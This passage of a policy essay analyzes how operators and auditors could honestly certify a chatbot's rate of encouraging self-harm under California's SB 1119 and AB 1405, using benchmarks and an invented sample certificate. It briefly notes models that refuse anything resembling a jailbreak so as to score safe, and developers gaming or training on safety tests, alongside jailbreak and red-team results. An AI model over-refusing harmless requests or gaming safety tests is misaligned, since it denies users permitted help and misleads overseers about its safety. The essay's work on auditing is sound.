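| A reliable way to calculate rare failures | Yes, microbes die at a regular rate | Not needed for an 80% standard | Partly, from the failure rates of parts | No |
| A product that stays the same | Yes, with monitoring | Yes | Yes, with a review of each change | Only if the operator freezes it |
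| A known range of users or conditions | Yes | Yes | Mostly, leaving out sabotage | No |
| A failure that people can recognize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often disputed |

The first condition matters most for very low failure rates. Manufacturers justify rates of one in a million for sterile devices and one in a billion for aircraft by extrapolating from what they can observe. Chatbots have nothing comparable to the curve that describes how spores die during sterilization. Doubling the amount of safety training doesn't square the failure rate, and stacked filters often miss the same replies. The nearest equivalent is the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

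Operators could do more about the second condition, because they choose when to update a model. A regulator could require them to keep the tested version in service or test each new one. But even without updates, a model behaves differently as a conversation grows or the system adds notes to its memory, so two children using the same version may effectively have different products.

The population of users is harder to deal with. Teenagers can share a jailbreak with thousands of others in an afternoon, whereas four-year-olds don't go online to share ways of opening aspirin bottles. Aviation engineers can leave sabotage to security rules, but a chatbot operator can't ignore users who try to get around its safeguards if the law covers expected misuse. Testers can give a sealed bottle to 50 nursery-school children, but they can't ethically expose 50 suicidal teenagers to a chatbot to see whether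 it makes them worse, so they have to use simulated teenagers.

A regulator could make failures easier to recognize by defining encouragement narrowly. Among existing tests, the one for child-resistant packaging is probably the best model for chatbots, because it counts failures directly and checks that the product remains usable. But its panels of up to 200 children are far too small to show that a failure rate is very low.

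### How a court might have read AB 1064

A court could have interpreted "not foreseeably capable" the way courts interpreted the Delaney Clause, and refused to excuse even a tiny risk. Or it could have followed the Supreme Court's reading of "safe" and required a significant risk before banning a product.

The structure of the bill favors the Delaney reading. Both the bill and the Delaney Clause prohibit a product because of something it can do, regardless of how often it does it. The statute in the benzene case referred to safety and to what was "reasonably necessary", and it told an agency to set standards. AB 1064's central prohibition had neither feature. The proposed risk board had been removed from the bill, which left no regulator to choose a number, so a judge who wanted to allow one failure in a million would have had to invent the figure.

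Operators would have had some good replies. The bill used the word "foreseeably", which the Delaney Clause does not, and its findings referred to "adequate" protections. Both favored a softer reading. Operators could also have cited the maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law disregards trifles", but the EPA made much the same argument in *Les* and lost, and a court might have hesitated to call any risk of encouraging a child's suicide a trifle.

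The strictest reading of AB 1064 would have denied minors a whole class of products, whereas banning four pesticides from processed food leaves people with plenty to eat. Courts try to avoid readings that lead to absurd results, and some judges would have considered this one absurd. Others would have answered that a legislature is free to ban a product.

A court would probably have read "foreseeably" to exclude bizarre inputs but declined to set an acceptable failure rate for ordinary ones, leaving the legislature to fix the problem as *Les* left it to Congress. That would have been closer to how courts read the Delaney Clause than to the benzene decision. In California, the veto and SB 1119 settled the matter before a court had to rule.

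## What an operator or auditor could honestly certify

SB 1119 requires large operators to hire an outside auditor but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The auditor can truthfully certify a claim only if the evidence supports it as worded.

### The audits in SB 1119

Under SB 1119, an operator that admits children must have its first child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it launches the chatbot, whichever is later. It then needs an audit every two years and before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment links to a higher risk for children. A single audit can cover several comparable chatbots. Until 2032, operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, even though they did worse than general assistants in tests.

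The auditor examines policies and practices. The audit report must describe how the operator tries to meet each requirement, whether it follows its own rules, what precautions it took against the risks it identified, and how it tested those precautions. An auditor could accurately describe a thorough testing program without stating how often the chatbot encourages self-harm.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. In one, the lead auditor certifies the results "under penalty of perjury", but that version applies only if another bill, AB 1405, fails to become law and take effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of that year's statutes. Like most California laws, it takes effect on the following January 1, which meets the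 deadline. The certification under penalty of perjury is therefore not required, though the official summary at the top of SB 1119 still mentions it.

Auditors would have been careful about what they signed, because section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows is false. An auditor who swore that an open-ended chatbot could not encourage self-harm would have taken a serious risk, even if nobody ever found a failure.

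AB 1405 relies on professional discipline instead. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state registry may conduct these audits. They can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any important gaps in the evidence. The auditor then signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

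Existing chatbots need their first audit by the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins, so most of those audits will probably take place in 2028, before the ban applies. The perjury version of SB 1119 had its own detailed independence rules, but the version that applies leaves them to AB 1405, which imposes them only on registered auditors. Unless the registry opens early, these first audits may have little protection beyond SB 1119's general requirement that the auditor be an independent third party.

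Parents will see only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The attorney general gets a longer summary and can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2026, would have required annual audits, provided every report to the attorney general and given researchers access to aggregated audit data. Without those provisions, a careless sentence in the public summary could mislead many people before anyone outside the company could check it.

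### Four possible claims

An operator could truthfully claim that its chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm if the chatbot only picks from vetted, prewritten replies. For a model that writes its own replies, the operator would need a proof covering every possible conversation, and nobody has one. A false claim is dangerous because a parent who believes it has less reason to check on a child who is using the chatbot in a crisis.

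"No failures found in these tests" is much easier to support, because it is true if the tests took place and the graders found nothing. But it could describe 50 conversations or 5 million, and the operator may have chosen which tests to report. A chatbot that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of passing a test of 500. An operator that allows itself three attempts, with fresh conversations each time, has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. To make the claim honestly, an operator has to report the number of tests and all the attempts, including the failed ones.

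Third, an operator could certify with 95% confidence that the chatbot's failure rate is below some limit for a stated population and version. The operator would need a sample that represents that population, a measured error rate for the judge, and a version that stays the same throughout the test. This claim is the most informative about how the chatbot behaves, but it is misleading without its qualifications. For example, a limit for English-speaking teenagers who aren't trying to bypass the chatbot's safeguards doesn't apply to a teenager using a jailbreak from a forum. A certificate can also be wrong despite the 95% confidence. If 100 operators each tested a chatbot that failed at exactly the limit, about five would pass.

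The last claim, that the operator followed recognized precautions, is closest to what an SB 1119 audit examines. An auditor can check it by reading records, inspecting settings and interviewing staff. Readers who take the claim as a measurement of safety will be misled, since an operator can follow every step of a protocol that doesn't work.

It is also unclear for now which precautions count as recognized. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. According to Gizmodo, a companion law, SB 813, creates a commission to write voluntary AI safety standards. Until such standards exist, the auditor should name each precaution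 so that readers can judge it.

An operator would do best to make the third and fourth claims together. The measured rate indicates whether the precautions work under test conditions. The precautions offer some protection in conversations the test didn't cover, such as those with a new kind of attack.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an imaginary product, with invented numbers.

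| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Example Companion 4.2, with the model, system prompt, output filter and memory settings in use on March 1, 2029 |
| Definition of failure | A reply that a reasonable reader of the whole conversation would take to urge self-harm or suicide, approve of either, or recommend either |
| Test distribution | Simulated English text conversations of up to 60 exchanges with users aged 13 to 17 who show signs of suicide or self-harm risk and are not trying to defeat the safeguards |
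| Number of tests | 60,000 conversations, each from a different scenario; no earlier attempts |
| Failures found | 2 |
| Judge error | The judge model caught 276 of 300 planted failures; clinicians read every conversation it flagged |
| Upper confidence bound | 1 failure in 7,000 conversations, at 95% confidence |
| Meaning in use | Up to about 10 failures a week, at 70,000 such conversations a week |
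| Attacker effort | 60 paid adult testers with five hours each and no automated search; 4 caused a failure |
| Omissions | Missed or late response to risk in 18% of conversations |
| Not tested | Other languages, voice, images, and relationships lasting more than one conversation |
| Expiry | September 1, 2029, or the first change to the model, prompt, filter or memory settings, if earlier |

The observed rate is one failure in 30,000 conversations. The bound is higher because two failures in 60,000 tests could easily come from a chatbot with a higher true rate, and the judge might have missed others. Setting aside half of the 5% margin for each source of error gives a limit of about 1 in 8,300 for the failures that the judge can catch, and a sensitivity of at least 88% for the judge. Together they give a bound of 1 in 7,300, rounded to 1 in 7,000 in the certificate to be safe.

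Attackers need a separate entry because their result is a share of people. Four of 60 testers succeeded, so up to about 15% of comparable testers could make the chatbot fail in five hours. That is much worse than 1 in 7,000, and a parent of a determined teenager should know both figures.

The weakest entry is the 60,000 different scenarios. Vowels and colleagues built the 200 simulated users in K-Bench from a design with 122 variables, including grief, trauma, earlier risk and willingness to disclose. Such a design could produce tens of thousands of combinations, but many would lead to nearly the same conversation. If the 60,000 conversations provided only as much evidence as 6,000 independent ones, the bound an auditor could honestly certify would be roughly ten times higher.

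The certificate includes omissions because otherwise an operator could improve its headline number by deploying a chatbot that ignores distress. The expiry date is much stricter than SB 1119's two-year cycle. Under the law, an operator needs a new audit before a substantial modification only if its own assessment finds an increased risk, but the update that most needs a new audit may be one whose dangers the operator has overlooked.

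A public summary of the certificate could read: "In 60,000 simulated conversations with at-risk teenagers, this version encouraged self-harm twice. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 7,000. Some of the testers who tried to make it encourage self-harm succeeded."

### What existing grades certify

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, grades chatbots on self-harm in its AILuminate benchmark. A reply violates the benchmark's standard on suicide and self-harm if it enables, encourages or endorses the act, so the standard covers more than encouragement. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", for each hazard and overall.

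Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference, a composite of the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A chatbot with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference is "Good", and one with less than half as many is "Very Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating replies. None of the systems graded under version 1.0 reached it, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

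Even an "Excellent" grade on self-harm alone would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. MLCommons keeps 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test, or about 1,000 for each of its 12 hazards if divided evenly. A chatbot with no violations in 1,000 prompts could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the threshold. Each test also consists of one artificial prompt and one reply, which leaves out the long conversations where safeguards weaken. MLCommons acknowledges this and warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

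The benchmark has since reached version 1.4. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used that version as the baseline for testing eight open models under attack. Across 11 hazards, including suicide and self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks. The judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, so both figures may be too high.

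These are averages across hazards, and the test is too small to certify anything about self-harm. The researchers applied each attack to the same 24 base prompts per hazard. If each base prompt counts as one independent test, a model with a perfect record on self-harm could still have a failure rate of up to 12%. The researchers also chose the prompts partly by how models responded to them, so they aren't a random sample of what a teenager might write.

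The scoring is more promising because, under version 1.4 of the standard, graders consider "legitimization" and "enablement" separately. Roughly, legitimization means making the harm seem acceptable, and enablement means helping someone do it. A certificate about encouragement would mainly need the legitimization assessment.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) covers only suicide risk but uses whole conversations. The version described has 100 simulated users, up from ten originally. Ninety have some level of suicide risk and ten have none. The recommended test runs two conversations of up to 30 turns with each user. A judge model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, and rates how well the chatbot detects risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, offers support, and respects the limits of an AI.

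For each of its five dimensions, VERA-MH gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot followed best practice, was suboptimal, or had a high potential for harm. It sets no pass mark. The last dimension is the closest to encouragement because it includes not fueling harmful behavior, but it also covers whether the chatbot reminds users of its limitations. If each of the 90 at-risk users counts as one test, a chatbot with a perfect record could still have a failure rate of about 3%. VERA-MH is therefore more useful for finding out what a chatbot does badly than for certifying that it rarely fails.

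VERA-MH comes mostly from employees of Spring Health, a mental health company. Spring Health used it to score its own AI, which received 82 out of 100, and reported that the AI outperformed general-purpose chatbots. The company also described how it had changed its protocols and improved its score, which is a good use of a test. But the score is a poor certificate, because a customer can't tell from it how many conversations contained a harmful reply, and because the company helped design the test. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work should exclude this kind of arrangement from official audits.

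### Choosing an acceptable rate

A certificate reports a rate, but someone still has to decide whether it is low enough.

One approach is to derive an acceptable failure rate from expected harm. Belli and colleagues put OpenAI's estimate of at-risk ChatGPT users at 1.2 million a week, or about 62 million conversations a year if each has one a week. If society would tolerate at most one death a year from encouragement by the chatbot, and one failure in 10,000 leads to a death, the acceptable rate is about one failure in 6,200 conversations. If one failure in 100 leads to a death, it is about one in 620,000. Nobody has measured how often a failure leads to a death, so whoever does the calculation can pick a value that justifies almost any limit they already prefer.

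A limit on total deaths also favors small companies, since an app with a thousandth of ChatGPT's at-risk users could fail a thousand times as often per conversation and still meet it. A regulator would need to set a maximum failure rate per conversation as well.

Vowels and colleagues note that people who need mental health support often face long delays, high costs or stigma, while a chatbot is private, cheap and available at any hour. Belli and colleagues cite research finding that one in eight American adolescents and young adults already uses AI chatbots for mental health support. A strict limit could lead to deaths if it removes a chatbot that was talking some of them out of suicide.

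A failure rate isn't acceptable, however, just because a chatbot's benefits exceed its harms. Suppose a chatbot prevents one death in every 100,000 at-risk conversations, and one in 10,000 of its failures causes a death. It could encourage self-harm in 10% of those conversations before it caused as many deaths as it prevented. That rate would be unacceptable if a better design could keep the benefit and avoid most of the failures. The benefit people would lose under a ban is a reason not to ban a useful chatbot, but it can't determine how safe the chatbot should be.

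Trained human responders are a more intuitive standard. Parents might reasonably ask that a chatbot be no more likely to encourage self-harm than a crisis counselor, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable measurement for counselors. The reference replies in DistressBench can't provide one. Rein and colleagues explain that clinicians revised them from a language model's drafts, so they don't show how counselors respond on a live crisis line. A fair comparison would give counselors the same conversations as the chatbot, in real time, and have graders mark both sets of replies without knowing who wrote them.

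Even if a chatbot and human counselors encouraged self-harm at equal rates, those rates might not be equally acceptable. A flaw in a popular model can affect everyone who sends a similar message, while a counselor's bad habit affects only that counselor's callers. On the other hand, a teenager who opens a chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to.

The remaining standard is comparison with the best available model. The evidence for this standard already exists, and the standard fits the tort law test of whether a safer design was feasible. In DistressBench, the best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%. On calming a crisis, the best score was 74.6% and the median was 46.0%.

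The leader's exact score would be a poor legal limit, because small differences in score often mean little. Rein and colleagues could statistically distinguish only 11 of the 24 neighboring pairs in their ranking. The best model may also perform badly, as the DistressBench leader did when it met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. Under a rule that compares chatbots only with one another, it would pass even if every chatbot were dangerous.

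A workable rule would probably combine a fixed maximum rate with a requirement to stay statistically close to the best comparable products. Choosing the maximum would be partly a political judgment, as it was for sterile devices and aircraft. Legislators or a regulator should set it openly, because otherwise each operator will set its own.

### The objection that a rate permits a quota of harm

Some people will find any such number offensive. A certificate for the imaginary product could be read as permission to encourage ten teenagers a week to hurt themselves, even though none of them agreed to that risk.

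The failures would happen whether or not anyone published the bound, and parents are better off knowing it. The bound is the highest rate that the tests couldn't rule out, so the true rate could be far lower. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that has met the limit may stop trying to reduce failures. It might even loosen a safeguard that annoys users if it expects to stay within the limit.

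The certificate therefore shouldn't excuse individual failures. An operator should have to investigate every failure it learns about and fix the cause if it reasonably can, even if its overall failure rate is well below the limit. A family should be able to sue regardless of the certificate, and nothing in SB 1119 makes a clean audit a complete defense. The limit should also fall as the best products improve.

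### Gaming the tests

VERA-MH is open source, so anyone can check its methods, but developers can also use its simulated users to train their models to pass the test. A model plays the user, so the conversations are new each time and a developer's model can't pass just by memorizing the right replies.

Private test sets like K-Bench's offer more protection. AILuminate and DistressBench each keep about half of their material private. DistressBench's public and private halves have a similar mix of users and situations, so a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks from the public but keep the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers, which is a sensible compromise between secrecy and outside scrutiny.

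Private test prompts become less secret with use, because each prompt sent to a commercial chatbot passes through the operator's servers, where staff could record it. An auditor should therefore generate new conversations for each certificate and avoid accounts that the operator can identify as the auditor's.

A chatbot can also pass a safety test by being useless. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to direct requests. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when it is harmless. The researchers recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability, because a system that does nothing would also score as safe.

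Test designers can overlook serious flaws. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of the first MLCommons safety benchmark identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate, but many more problems turned up in the following months.

### Checking the certificate after release

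Incidents in real use can reveal problems that tests missed. SB 1119 requires operators to let third parties report incidents to them, and the attorney general to set up a public complaint system by January 1, 2028. That is a year before the first audits are due, so some auditors will have complaints to examine. An earlier draft would have let people see the reports that others had submitted to an operator. The final law doesn't require this, which makes it harder for a family to find out whether their case is part of a pattern.

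Incident reports can provide evidence against a certificate. If the imaginary chatbot failed at exactly its certified limit, it would average ten failures a week, and 16 or more would occur in only about one week in 20. Sixteen confirmed reports in a week would therefore be good grounds for suspending the certificate and testing again. A week without reports would prove very little, because a child who receives a reply that encourages self-harm may not see anything wrong with it, or may be ashamed to show it to an adult.

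The operator could learn more by running the judge model on real conversations. The imaginary product has 70,000 at-risk conversations a week, so one week would provide more at-risk conversations with real teenagers than the entire certification test has in total. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have about 700 false alarms to read. The operator would have to scan every conversation, including those its crisis classifier labeled harmless, or it would miss teenagers whose distress the classifier can't detect. Children would lose some privacy, and they should know that before they start typing.
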